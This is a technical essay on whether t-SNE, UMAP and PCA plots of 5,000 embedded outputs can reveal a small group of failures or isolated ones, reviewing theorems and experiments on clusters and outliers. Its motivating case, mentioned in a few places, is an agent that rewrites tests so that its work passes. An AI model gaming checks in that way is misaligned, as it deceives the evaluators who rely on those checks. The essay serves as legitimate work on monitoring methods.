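Suppose an output has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. At α = 1, all six dots must be less than *r* from the central dot and at least *r* from one another. In two dimensions, only five dots can meet both conditions, so the plot must misrepresent at least one relation. Relaxing α to 0.5 raises the limit to about 19. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of dots that can fit, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of neighbours.

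Snoeck and colleagues turn this packing argument into a bound for nearly all networks. For *n* of at least 82, and for all but a fraction 2^(−*n*/5) of the possible networks on *n* points, the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

*d* ≥ (log *n* − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α))

A faithful projection needs more dimensions as the number of points grows, and no fixed number of dimensions is enough for all data sizes. The bound holds for any way of measuring distance in the projection, including ones that can't be drawn on paper. To include them all, Snoeck and colleagues use a general definition of dimension based on how many small balls it takes to cover a large one. By this definition, a flat page has dimension 3.

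The bound is weak at the sample sizes evaluators use. For 5,000 outputs and α = 1, it requires only 1.7 dimensions, which a flat plot satisfies. It passes 3 only when there are more than about a million outputs. Snoeck and colleagues have a far stronger result for ordinary Euclidean distance at α = 1, where most networks need at least *n*/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or 333 for 5,000 outputs. But in a typical network of this kind, each output is a neighbour of about half the others, whereas the neighbour lists behind t-SNE and UMAP usually have a few dozen entries. If every point has the same small number *k* of neighbours, the lower bound falls to roughly log *n* / log log *n*, and a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *n* is enough.

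The theorems therefore show that the problem grows with the data, but they don't show that a particular plot of 5,000 outputs is bad. Measurements on real data are better evidence of how much a plot loses. In two-dimensional plots of 23,822 mouse brain cells, Coda and colleagues found that t-SNE kept 60% of each cell's 30 nearest neighbours, UMAP 58% and PCA 11%, so even t-SNE lost 40%.

### Clustered data

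One might hope that the task becomes easier when the data has clear clusters. Snoeck and colleagues test this with random networks made of *k* clusters, in which two points from the same cluster are neighbours with probability *a* and two points from different clusters with a lower probability *b*. They measure how pronounced the clusters are by ξ = *a* − *b* + *ab*. With high probability, the number of dimensions must satisfy

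*d* ≥ ((1 − ξ) log *n* + ξ log(*k*/2*c*)) / log(8/α)

where *c* is the size of the largest cluster divided by the average cluster size, or any larger number. The formula is a weighted average of two cases. If every point is a neighbour of every other point in its cluster, ξ is 1 and only the number of clusters matters. Otherwise the total number of points still counts. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, within-cluster links are 50 times as likely as links between clusters, yet ξ is only 0.495 and log *n* keeps half its weight. For α above 1, the required number of dimensions grows with log *n* even when every cluster is fully linked.

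For a single group of failures, the bound at ξ = 1 rules out nothing. With 50 failures and 4,950 ordinary outputs, *k* is 2 and *c* is 1.98, so *k*/2*c* is about 0.5 and its logarithm is negative. One could draw each group as a single dot and put the two dots far apart. This plot would hide all differences within the majority but show the failures perfectly.

Snoeck and colleagues stress that their results concern neighbourhoods rather than whole clusters, and do not contradict earlier proofs that t-SNE separates well-defined clusters. A plot can scramble the neighbours inside every cluster and still keep the clusters apart. The paper leaves open what share of neighbourhoods a projection can preserve in a fixed number of dimensions, such as the two of a plot. Its theorems also do not show which points lose their neighbours. The errors might all fall within the majority, where they would matter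 little to an evaluator looking for failures, or they might fall on the 50 failures. Average neighbour recall would barely differ between the two cases, because losing every neighbour of all 50 failures lowers it by only about one percentage point. Where the errors fall depends on how the projection method treats small groups.

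## How t-SNE and UMAP place a small compact group

PCA misses small groups because it ranks directions by their share of the total variance, to which a small group adds little. t-SNE and UMAP place each output according to its own nearest neighbours, so 50 similar failures are not at a disadvantage merely because there are 4,950 ordinary outputs elsewhere. Both algorithms give each output a fixed amount of affinity to divide among its neighbours. This becomes a problem when a group is too small to supply enough neighbours for its own members, because the remaining affinity goes to the majority.

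### The t-SNE algorithm

t-SNE first computes an affinity from each output to every other. From output *i* to output *j* it is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where *d*ᵢⱼ is their distance in full dimension and the sum runs over all outputs except *i*. The numerator falls with distance along a bell curve of width σᵢ. The denominator makes the affinities from each output sum to 1.

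The user controls the widths through the perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*). An even split of an output's affinity among 30 neighbours gives a perplexity of 30, and an uneven split among the same 30 gives a lower one. For each output, t-SNE searches for the σᵢ that produces the chosen perplexity, often 30. The widths are therefore small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones.

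The affinity from *i* to *j* usually differs from that from *j* to *i*, so t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of outputs:

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

It then computes a matching quantity for the dots on the plot. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two dots,

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *r*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *r*ₖₗ²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. The function (1 + *r*²)⁻¹ is the Student-t kernel that gives t-SNE its first letter. It falls much more slowly than a bell curve. At a distance of 5 it is still 1/26, while exp(−*r*²), which the older SNE used, is about one in 70 billion. Dots that are only moderately similar can therefore drift far apart at little cost, which relieves the crowding described in the previous section.

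Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the *q*s match the *p*s:

KL = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

The measure penalises t-SNE more for separating the failures from each other than for placing ordinary outputs among them. If the plot gives a pair of close neighbours a tenth of the affinity they should have, the pair adds 2.3*p*ᵢⱼ to the total, a large penalty because *p*ᵢⱼ is large. If the plot puts two unrelated outputs side by side, their term is nearly zero because *p*ᵢⱼ is nearly zero. That mistake raises the total only indirectly, because the *q*s sum to 1 and a high value for the wrong pair leaves less for the right ones.

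Each step of the descent moves dot *i* towards or away from dot *j* in proportion to (*p*ᵢⱼ − *q*ᵢⱼ) *r*ᵢⱼ / (1 + *r*ᵢⱼ²). The dots attract each other if they are too far apart for their affinity and repel each other if they are too close. Standard implementations multiply all the *p*s by 12 for the first 250 or so steps. This "early exaggeration" strengthens the attraction and pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move past one another.

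### The UMAP algorithm

UMAP starts with a neighbour list of fixed length *k*, the n_neighbors setting, which is 15 by default. Let ρᵢ be the distance from output *i* to its nearest neighbour. The affinity from *i* to a neighbour *j* on its list is

*v*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

and the affinity to anything off the list is zero. Because of the subtraction, the nearest neighbour always has an affinity of 1, however far away it is. UMAP then chooses σᵢ so that the affinities on the list sum to log₂ *k*, or about 3.9 when *k* is 15. McInnes and colleagues settled on the logarithm after experiments and do not derive it from their theory.

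To combine the two directions, UMAP treats the affinities as probabilities that a link exists and computes the probability that at least one of them does:

*v*ᵢⱼ = *v*(*j*|*i*) + *v*(*i*|*j*) − *v*(*j*|*i*) *v*(*i*|*j*)

On the plot, the matching quantity is *w*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *a* *r*ᵢⱼ²ᵇ)⁻¹. UMAP fits *a* and *b* to a setting for how closely dots may pack. Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, which argues for running a clustering algorithm on UMAP's output, quote values of 1.929 and 0.7915. With both constants at 1, the function would be the Student-t kernel. UMAP then minimises the cross-entropy

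C = Σ [ *v*ᵢⱼ log(*v*ᵢⱼ / *w*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − *v*ᵢⱼ) log((1 − *v*ᵢⱼ) / (1 − *w*ᵢⱼ)) ]

The first term pulls linked dots together. The second directly penalises unlinked dots that lie close together, which t-SNE does only through the shared total. Computing the second term for every pair would take too long, so UMAP uses a sample. It picks links with a probability equal to their affinity, pulls the two linked dots together, and pushes one of them away from a few dots chosen at random. If the group has 10 members among 5,000 outputs, 99.8% of those random dots lie outside it. Members are therefore pushed away from the majority far more often than from one another, which should help a small group to stay tight and separate.

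### What happens as the group shrinks

At a perplexity of 30, a group of 50 points can keep all its affinity within the group, because each point has 49 neighbours there. In a group of 10, each point has only nine, and even an equal split among them gives a perplexity of 9. t-SNE therefore widens σᵢ until points outside the group receive enough affinity to raise the perplexity to 30, however far away those points are.

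The leak has a minimum size. Suppose a member gives a share ε of its affinity to *M* outsiders in equal parts and the rest to its *g* fellow members in equal parts. The entropy is then

−ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) log *g* + ε log *M*

and it has to equal log 30. With *g* = 9 and all 4,990 outsiders sharing equally, ε is 13%. Fast implementations compute affinities only for a neighbour list, typically three times as long as the perplexity. With a list of 90, *M* is 81 and ε is 28%. If the shares are uneven, the leak has to be larger still.

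UMAP's rule is far easier to satisfy. No affinity exceeds 1, so a point needs at least four fellow members to reach a sum of 3.9 within its group. Only groups of fewer than five must have some affinity to outside points, however far away those points are.

| Size of the group among 5,000 outputs | t-SNE, perplexity 30, all outsiders equal | t-SNE, perplexity 30, list of 90 | UMAP, n_neighbors 15 |
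|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 28% | 0% |
| 5 | 21% | 43% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 74% |

*Smallest share of a member's affinity that must go outside the group. This is an illustration about affinities, not a measured layout.*

In UMAP, the share of a member's affinity that goes to outsiders reaches its minimum of zero only when the outsiders are far away. For example, if each member of a group of 10 has its nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.4 and the other eight at 0.5, its list of 15 still has room for six ordinary outputs. These receive about 2% of its affinity if they are 0.8 away and about 14% if they are 0.6 away. This qualifies the warning by McInnes and colleagues that features on a smaller scale than n_neighbors will be lost. A group smaller than the list does acquire links to the majority, but they are very faint if the group is distant.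 Lengthening the list raises the minimum group size slowly. With n_neighbors at 100, the affinities have to sum to 6.6, and eight tight points are enough to reach that total.

The two algorithms also treat one-sided links differently. An ordinary output has many ordinary neighbours, so it has almost no affinity for the failures, even when they have some for it. t-SNE averages the two directions, which halves such links, so the 28% of a failure's affinity that goes to ordinary outputs becomes about 16% of its combined affinity. UMAP's formula keeps one-sided links at full strength.

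Even with a leak of 28%, most of the affinity stays in the group, so the ten dots will probably stay together. Their position is less certain. If the leak goes to thousands of outputs all over the plot, the pulls largely cancel out. If all ten failures have the same 81 ordinary outputs as neighbors, the pulls add up, and the failures may settle against that clump or inside it. They would then form a small knot that is easy to miss without knowing where to look.

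A lower perplexity removes the leak. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) notes that a sensible perplexity is roughly the expected cluster size, but the size of an unknown group of failures is also unknown. A perplexity of 8 would suit a group of 10, but it would also tend to break the majority into small clumps, and the failures would not stand out among them. At the other extreme, Li and Mossel prove that if the perplexity is at least *n* − 1, the arrangement with the lowest KL divergence puts every dot at the same point.

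We can't tell from the arithmetic which method is safer. According to de Bodt and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP plots differ mainly because UMAP's attraction is stronger, and the choice of affinities matters little. Attraction tightens a group, but it also acts on any links between the group and its surroundings.

### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems show that t-SNE keeps clusters together or apart under certain conditions, and both concern the early exaggeration phase. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, prove that a cluster's dots contract exponentially fast until the cluster's diameter on the plot is at most

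*c* *h* (α Σ *p*ᵢⱼ + 1/*n*)

where α is the exaggeration factor, *h* the step size, *c* a constant, and the sum covers one member's affinities to all outputs outside the cluster. The theorem requires every pair in a cluster of *m* outputs to have an affinity of at least 1/(10*nm*). The threshold depends on the cluster's size, so small clusters are not excluded. If each of the 50 failures splits its affinity evenly among the others, every pair has ten times the required amount. The result also applies to one cluster at a time, so it can hold for the failures even if the majority has no clear structure.

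But the leak weakens the guarantee. Linderman and Steinerberger recommend setting α to about *n*/10 and *h* to about 1, and they estimate *c* at roughly 10, which they consider conservative. The dots start in a square 0.02 wide. For the group of 50, with no leak, the bound on the final diameter is 0.002, a tenth of the starting width. For the group of 10, with a leak of 28%, the bound is 0.14, seven times the starting width, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any contraction. With the common settings of 12 for α and 200 for *h*, the bound is 0.4 even for the group of 50, which may still contract, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

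Contraction is also not separation, since two clusters could shrink to the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that this is extremely unlikely from a random start but do not prove it. Arora and colleagues do prove separation, by following the centre of each cluster and showing that it moves too little for two centres to meet. They need stronger assumptions:

- Each of the *k* clusters has at least 0.1*n*/*k* outputs.
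- *k* is far smaller than the fifth root of *n*.
- Distances within a cluster are nearly equal, and distances between clusters are larger by a margin that grows with log *n*.
- The exaggeration factor is far larger than *k*²√*n* log *n* and far smaller than *n*.

These conditions exclude the 50 failures. A group of 50 among 5,000 outputs is large enough only if there are at least ten clusters, but the number of clusters must be far below the fifth root of *n*, which is 5.5 here. A group that makes up 1% of the data can meet both requirements only when *n* is far above 100,000. The usual exaggeration factor of 12 also fails the conditions, which even with two clusters require a value well above 2,400 and well below 5,000.

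The condition on distances is also strict. Suppose outputs in the same cluster are typically 0.8 apart and outputs in different clusters are 1.41 times as far apart, as in an earlier example. The theorem then applies only if no two outputs in the same cluster are closer than about 0.76, so one pair of near-duplicate transcripts would violate the condition.

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked both sets of conditions on real and synthetic datasets, none of which met either set. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within clusters fell short of the affinity that Linderman and Steinerberger require. The digit images that Linderman and Steinerberger used as their real-life example also failed, yet t-SNE separated those digits well, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a good plot.

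Li and Mossel tested whether groups stay separate after early exaggeration ends. They took 1,000 random points on a sphere in 20 dimensions, excluding a wide band around the equator, and ran t-SNE with mostly default settings. The two caps appeared as separate clusters in the final plot, although the arrangement inside each cluster had little relation to the original neighbourhoods. Each cap held about half the points, so the test provides little evidence about a group of 50 or 10.

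### Small groups that survived

The best evidence that t-SNE can show very small groups comes from de Bodt and colleagues' plot of 3,450 human genotypes. It contained several clusters of just a few genotypes, each a single family of parents and siblings. If the perplexity was near 30, at least 43% of a five-person family's affinity had to go to genotypes outside it, so a group can still form a cluster despite such a large share. But relatives share so much of their genome that a family is an unusually tight group, and failures of one kind may be much looser.

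UMAP grouped the same data into tighter but larger clusters that corresponded to whole regions, such as East Asia or Europe. The same difference appeared in text embeddings of Wikipedia paragraphs, where UMAP separated the large topics more clearly and t-SNE brought out subtopics such as individual countries. These examples favour t-SNE for showing a group of failures that differs only moderately from the outputs around it.

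Results from medical imaging suggest the opposite. Islam and Fleischer (2024), in *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets Using UMAP*, looked for faulty images in public X-ray collections. They passed each image through a neural network trained on everyday photographs, took the numbers from its final layer, and projected them with UMAP. The plots showed a few large masses surrounded by small satellite clusters. In a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays that should all have been frontal views, one satellite consisted of side views, of which Islam and Fleischer found 92 in all. Another contained 47 images, 46 of them from a single patient. This second group formed its own cluster even though it was smaller than n_neighbors, which was set to 50.

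In a second collection of 223,414 images, with n_neighbors at 10, one satellite held 19 images of pure noise, fewer than one in 10,000 of the collection. Other satellites held 107 images with block-shaped artefacts and 88 with vertical stripes. When Islam and Fleischer projected the same data with PCA, t-SNE and two newer methods, TriMap and PaCMAP, the 88 striped images were scattered among the normal ones. Giving t-SNE four times the usual attraction throughout the run did not bring them together.

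The comparison favors UMAP because Islam and Fleischer identified the striped images from a UMAP satellite and then checked whether other methods isolated them too. This test would miss any group that t-SNE isolates but UMAP doesn't. The leak can't explain why t-SNE failed to isolate the striped images, because 88 images are ample for a perplexity of 30. The t-SNE run may have been too short. It had 750 steps for 223,414 images, and Linderman and Steinerberger point out that with standard settings, clusters contract more slowly above roughly 20,000 points.

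The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of projection. With networks trained on chest X-rays, the striped images were scattered even in the UMAP plot. Those networks had learned to recognise diseases and were apparently insensitive to the stripes.

Islam and Fleischer also describe a way to find failures that are too few to form their own cluster. They suspected that a set of 5,106 finger X-rays contained some mislabelled chest X-rays, so they added 100 known chest X-rays and ran UMAP on everything. The added images formed a cluster that also contained two images labelled "finger", both of which were actually chest X-rays. A team could add known examples of a rewritten test to its 5,000 outputs and read any outputs that appear among them, though this works only for kinds of failure the team has already thought of.

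UMAP's strong attraction may explain both the genotype and the X-ray results. It merges groups that have substantial links to their surroundings, such as families within a population, but has little effect on a group whose links are almost all between its own members. If so, t-SNE would be the better choice for a group near the majority, and UMAP for a distant one. This explanation fits two cases, but nobody seems to have tested it directly on groups of known size and distance.

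### Clusters that t-SNE failed to draw

Yang and colleagues present five datasets with clear clusters that did not appear in t-SNE plots. The datasets range from 58,000 sensor readings from a space shuttle to 11 million simulated particle collisions. To show that the clusters were real, they sorted the table of affinities by cluster and found nearly all the strong affinities in blocks along the diagonal, so the input to the plotting step contained the cluster information. Three of the t-SNE plots showed a single diamond made of many small pieces, with no major clusters. The other two showed a ball and what they call a hairball.

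Changing the perplexity between 10 and 150 did not reveal the clusters in the three smallest datasets. One alternative algorithm optimised better, reaching a lower KL divergence on all three, but its plots still lacked the clusters. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed them clearly, even though its plots had a higher KL divergence. On these data, the problem is therefore t-SNE's objective, and a longer or better run would not have fixed it.

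The missing clusters were mostly large, with thousands of members, whereas an evaluator worries about missing a small group. At a perplexity of 30, each member of a large cluster has strong ties to only a tiny part of it, so little holds the cluster together. A group of 50 failures avoids this problem because each member's neighbours can include most of the group. But if the majority breaks into a hundred pieces, the intact group of failures looks like another piece of about the same size.

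### One inserted point

Adding a single point can also make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) starts with 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, drawn from two bell-shaped clusters that t-SNE shows clearly. Bergam and colleagues then add one point at the mean of the data, and the new t-SNE plot shows a single mass, while the PCA plot barely changes. The same thing happens with 1,000 and with 5,000 points.

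This happens because points in a high-dimensional cluster are closer to its centre than to each other. Suppose each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions. Two points from the same cluster are then typically √4,000, or about 63, apart. Each point is only about √2,000, or 45, from the cluster's centre, because that distance includes one point's random deviations instead of two points'. If the two clusters are not too far apart, the mean of all the data is almost as close to each point as its cluster's centre is. The space around that mean is otherwise empty, so a point placed there becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point.

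At a perplexity of 30, the entropy formula above implies that the inserted point can account for about half of every other point's affinity, or almost 40% if the neighbour list is limited to 90 points. To keep the perplexity at 30 with such a dominant neighbour, t-SNE also has to widen σᵢ, which makes the affinities to the remaining neighbours more equal. Points from both clusters now have their highest affinity to the inserted point, so t-SNE gathers them around it.

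Bergam and colleagues prove an extreme version for a perplexity of 1, at which each point gives all its affinity to its nearest neighbour. They compare two datasets:

1. In one, all points are equally far apart, so there are no clusters at all.
2. In the other, the points form two equal halves, and the squared distance between points is 1 within a half and 3 between halves. The silhouette score is 0.42.

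Adding the mean to the second dataset creates a point whose squared distance from every other point is 1 − 1/(2*n*), just under 1. The mean is then every other point's nearest neighbour, as it is in the first dataset. At a perplexity of 1, this makes the two tables of affinities identical, so no version of t-SNE can tell the datasets apart. But nobody uses a perplexity of 1, and at 30 such a small difference in distance would have little effect. For ordinary settings, the evidence comes from the experiments.

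In one of those experiments, Bergam and colleagues embedded 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics, with 1,024 numbers per article, and added 220 artificial points. They made each point by running k-means with two clusters and averaging one of the two centres with ten random articles, so that the point linked articles from different topics. The silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot, measured against their true topics, fell by half. This shows that text embeddings are vulnerable, but the added points equalled about 10% of the number of articles and were all designed to do damage.

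A bland, generic output that resembles everything a little might have an embedding that points in nearly the same direction as the mean, though real outputs are not averages of other outputs. When all embeddings have length 1, none can lie exactly at the mean, but one can point in the same direction. If two outputs typically have a cosine similarity of 0.67, their embeddings are 0.81 apart, and an embedding in the direction of the mean would be only 0.60 from a typical one.

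A small, distinct group is better protected from a point inserted at the mean of the data than the two halves in the theorem are. With two equal halves, the mean lies midway between them. It is closer to each point than the other members of that point's half are whenever distances between the halves are less than 1.73 times those within them. With 4,950 ordinary outputs and 50 failures, the mean lies almost at the centre of the ordinary outputs. It is closer to the failures than they are to one another only if they are less than about 1.22 times as far from ordinary outputs as from each other. In the earlier example the ratio was 1.41, and the failures were 0.8 from one another but would be 0.98 from the inserted point. That point could disrupt the majority and still leave the failures' neighbour lists largely intact.

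In a test with 1,000 points, Bergam and colleagues found that inserting one point did much less damage in UMAP than in t-SNE, though inserting several could still change the shapes of the clusters considerably. UMAP's formulas may explain this. A point's nearest neighbour has an affinity of 1 however close it is, and with n_neighbors set to 15 the point's affinities add up to 3.9, so one inserted point can never account for more than 26% of the total. The other places on the point's neighbour list still go to members of its own cluster. Several inserted points can occupy more of those places, and about fifteen could fill the list.

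UMAP has a related problem with outputs that are as far as possible from everything else. UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a point that shares no features with any other, under a distance measure that has a maximum. All other points are equally far from it, so its neighbours are chosen at random and each gets full affinity. Enough such points connect the whole plot and erase its structure. UMAP therefore cuts links at the maximum distance for measures whose maximum is built into the software, and users can set a lower limit with the disconnection_distance parameter.

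Before plotting, a team can check whether any outputs already in the data act like the inserted point by counting how often each output appears in the neighbour lists of the others. If each list has 15 entries, an output appears in 15 lists on average. An output that appears in a thousand lists is acting as the inserted point did, and the team can remove it and see whether new groups emerge.

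## What happens to isolated failures and to distances between groups

Failures in a group of 50 can be each other's nearest neighbours, but a single failure's nearest neighbours are all ordinary outputs. Suppose that one of the 5,000 outputs contains a rewritten test, and that its embedding is far from all the others. t-SNE and UMAP still link it to its nearest neighbours and usually place its dot beside theirs. Both methods also lose most of the information about how far apart groups are. Both losses occur because each output's affinities depend on how its distances to other outputs compare with one another, and hardly at all on how large those distances are.

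### Neighbours for every output

Because t-SNE widens σᵢ until each output reaches the chosen perplexity, an output whose nearest neighbour is ten times as far away as usual still has affinities that sum to 1. After t-SNE averages the two directions, the total affinity of output *i* is

Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ = (1 + Σⱼ *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

The sum on the right is the affinity from other outputs to *i*. This sum is close to zero for an isolated output, because the others all have nearer neighbours. The 1 keeps the total from falling below 1/(2*n*). The average total is 1/*n*, so even the most remote output has at least half the average.

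This minimum is deliberate. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that a simpler formula, with one width for all points, fails for outliers. An outlier's affinities would all be tiny, so its dot could lie almost anywhere without much changing the error that t-SNE minimizes. Averaging the two directions ensures that every point noticeably affects the layout and that something always pulls an outlier towards the other dots.

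The plot has no matching adjustment, since the same formula converts distance to affinity for every pair of dots. In their slides, Bergam and colleagues compare the input affinities to a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours, and the plot's affinities to one that links all dots within a fixed radius. A remote output has as many links as any other in the first network, but it can have that many in the second only if its dot is close to other dots.

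### A limit on outliers in t-SNE plots

Bergam and colleagues prove a theorem about this mismatch. They measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the region spanned by all the other points by the diameter of those points (the largest distance between any two of them). If the diameter is below 1, they divide by 1 instead. A dataset's outlier number is the largest such value among its points. It is 1 if the most extreme point is one diameter away from the rest, and 0 if no point lies outside the region spanned by the others.

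The theorem says that no stationary t-SNE plot has an outlier number above 3.27, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. A plot is stationary if the forces on every dot cancel, so that the algorithm would stop moving them. The limit holds for every perplexity and every dataset, however extreme its outliers. The proof looks at the forces on the outlier's dot:

1. The pull towards the other dots is proportional to the outlier's total input affinity, which is at least 1/(2*n*).
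2. The push away from them is proportional to its total affinity on the plot. If the nearest other dot is at distance γ and the other dots have diameter β, this total is at most 1 / (2 + (*n* − 2)(1 + γ²)/(1 + β²)). It shrinks roughly with the square of γ/β.
3. The other dots all lie on the same side of the outlier, so their pulls cannot cancel one another out.
4. Beyond a certain ratio of γ to β, the pull must therefore exceed the push, and the dot moves inwards.

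The figure of 3.27 comes from assuming the worst case at each step, with the pull coming from the farthest dots and the push from the nearest.

The theorem alone gives an evaluator little reason to worry, because it allows a dot to sit three diameters away from everything else, where it would be obvious. Text embeddings don't usually contain more extreme outliers than that, since the outlier number in full dimension is at most 2 for embeddings of length 1.

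In practice, the dots end up much closer than the theorem requires. Suppose the other dots fill a disc 100 units across evenly, and the isolated output divides its affinity equally among them and receives none in return. The pull and the push then balance at a distance *D* from the centre, where

*D*² = *R*² + 2/*m*

Here *R* is the disc's radius and *m* is the average of 1/(1 + *r*²) over all pairs of dots in it, about 0.0027. This gives a *D* of 57, only 7 units outside the disc, and an outlier number of 0.07. This rough calculation agrees with Bergam and colleagues' experiments, in which t-SNE seldom produced an outlier number above 0.2. Sometimes the number was 0, with the outlier's dot among the others.

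The theorem concerns single points and does not show that compact groups vanish. If two similar failures lie far from everything else, neither has a high outlier number, because the diameter of the remaining points includes the distance to the other failure. The argument about forces doesn't apply to groups either. In a group of 50 similar failures, nearly all of each failure's affinity can be with the other 49, so almost nothing pulls the group back towards the majority.

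### Frauds and news articles

One experiment by Bergam and colleagues resembles the example of the 5,000 outputs. They sampled 5,050 financial transactions, including 50 frauds, from a dataset of 284,807 that contained 492 frauds. Each transaction consisted of 30 numbers. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, whereas t-SNE mixed them in.

PCA did well here even though frauds made up only 1% of the sample, presumably because they lay far out in directions that already had high variance. Its success therefore depends on how extreme the frauds were and may not carry over to text embeddings, where distances have an upper limit.

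The result for t-SNE is harder to interpret. According to Bergam and colleagues, every fraud had an outlier number above zero relative to the legitimate transactions. This is a weak condition in 30 dimensions. If the data were bell-shaped, a typical point would lie about 5.5 standard deviations from the centre, and the farthest of 5,000 other points in that direction would reach only about 3.7. A plane could then separate almost any point from the rest, including most of the legitimate ones. The paper doesn't report how often a fraud's nearest neighbours were other frauds. If those neighbours were mostly legitimate transactions, t-SNE reproduced the neighbour lists correctly and the frauds were never a compact group. The experiment is good evidence that t-SNE can hide unusual points that PCA reveals, but it does not show that t-SNE breaks up a group of 50.

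In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 outliers, with outlier numbers between 0.8 and 1, to the embeddings of 2,225 BBC News articles. The outliers made up a third of the combined data, but the t-SNE plot still showed the articles' topic clusters about as clearly as before. By contrast, inserting 220 points between topics in the earlier experiment had halved the silhouette score.

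The many outliers didn't form a large group of their own because they were random points around the mean of the data, and in 1,024 dimensions random directions are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose an outlier is 1.5 from the mean and a typical article is 0.7 from it. Two outliers are then about 2.12 apart, while an outlier and an article are only about 1.66 apart. Each outlier's nearest neighbours are therefore articles, so t-SNE spreads the outliers among the clusters. The same thing happened when Bergam and colleagues added 1, 10 or 100 outliers to two artificial clusters. In the PCA plots, the outliers were scattered and dominated the picture.

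A normal-looking plot is therefore no evidence that the data contains few strange outputs. An agent might fail in hundreds of ways, each unlike anything else it does, and the plot could still show the same clusters by codebase and task.

Li and Mossel study the extreme case in which every output is isolated. They return to their random points on a high-dimensional sphere, give every point the same width σ, and prove that the t-SNE plot with the lowest KL divergence puts almost all the dots in one tiny area. Because the affinities are nearly equal, the distances between dots should be nearly equal too, and on a flat page that is possible for so many dots only if the distances are close to zero. An actual run of t-SNE may never reach this arrangement.

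### Outliers in UMAP plots

UMAP also hides outliers. In the experiments by Bergam and colleagues, it tended to place them deeper inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often left them at the edge. With the BBC articles, UMAP's placement could blur the clusters themselves. The methods probably differ because t-SNE halves the strength of an outlier's one-sided links to its neighbours, while UMAP keeps them at full strength.

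In the clearest demonstration, Herrmann and colleagues used UMAP, with n_neighbors set to 15, to make a two-dimensional plot of data that already had only two dimensions. The data contained two clusters and two obvious outliers. UMAP kept the clusters but moved the outliers into them, so the outliers no longer looked unusual. In a second dataset, it also moved evenly scattered noise points into the nearest clusters. Losing dimensions cannot explain these results, because UMAP could have left every point where it was.

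Herrmann and colleagues suspect that UMAP loses outliers because it connects each point to at least one other, a rule its documentation calls local connectivity. Before computing affinities, UMAP subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour, ρᵢ, from all of that point's distances. For example, an ordinary point might have its nearest neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, and an outlier at 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and so on. After the subtraction, both have distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so their affinities are the same and the layout step has no information that one of them is remote. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that preserving outliers in UMAP plots may be generally impossible, and suggest running an outlier detection method on the data beforehand.

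They also tested a standard artificial dataset called Target, which has 770 points in six clusters, four of them consisting of just a few outliers. DBSCAN recovered the clusters perfectly from the original data, with an adjusted Rand index of 1. (This index measures how well two groupings agree, and is about 0 for a random grouping.) After UMAP, the best score was 0.97. The four small clusters have so few points that they hardly affect the index, so a team that chose its method by this score could lose some of its rarest groups and barely notice.

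Outliers can remain detectable in a UMAP plot. *Outlier detection using UMAP*, a tutorial from the umap-learn software library, looks for odd images among 70,000 handwritten digits. It scores each image by how crowded its surroundings are compared with those of its neighbours. Applied to the two coordinates of a default UMAP plot, the score picked out 100 digits, many of them badly warped or hard to recognise. They looked stranger than the 100 that the same score picked from the full 784 dimensions.

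This is a limited counterexample to the strongest reading of Herrmann and colleagues. The tutorial relies on visual inspection of the digits and has no list of true outliers to compare them with. An outlier score can also detect a dot slightly apart from its cluster that a person looking at 70,000 dots would miss. The tutorial is therefore some evidence that a team could find isolated failures by running an algorithm on the plot, but much weaker evidence that it could find them just by looking.

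The tutorial then changes how UMAP combines the two directions of a link. By default, UMAP uses the union, for which a link in one direction is enough. The alternative is the intersection, the probability that both links exist, which is close to zero for an outlier's one-sided links. The set_op_mix_ratio setting mixes the two, with 1 for the union and 0 for the intersection. At 0.25, a one-sided link keeps a quarter of its strength, while a link at full strength in both directions is unaffected. In the tutorial, more digits with unusually thick or thin lines and some clearly corrupted images stood out at this setting, but the plot had less overall structure because the intersection tends to break the data into many disconnected pieces.

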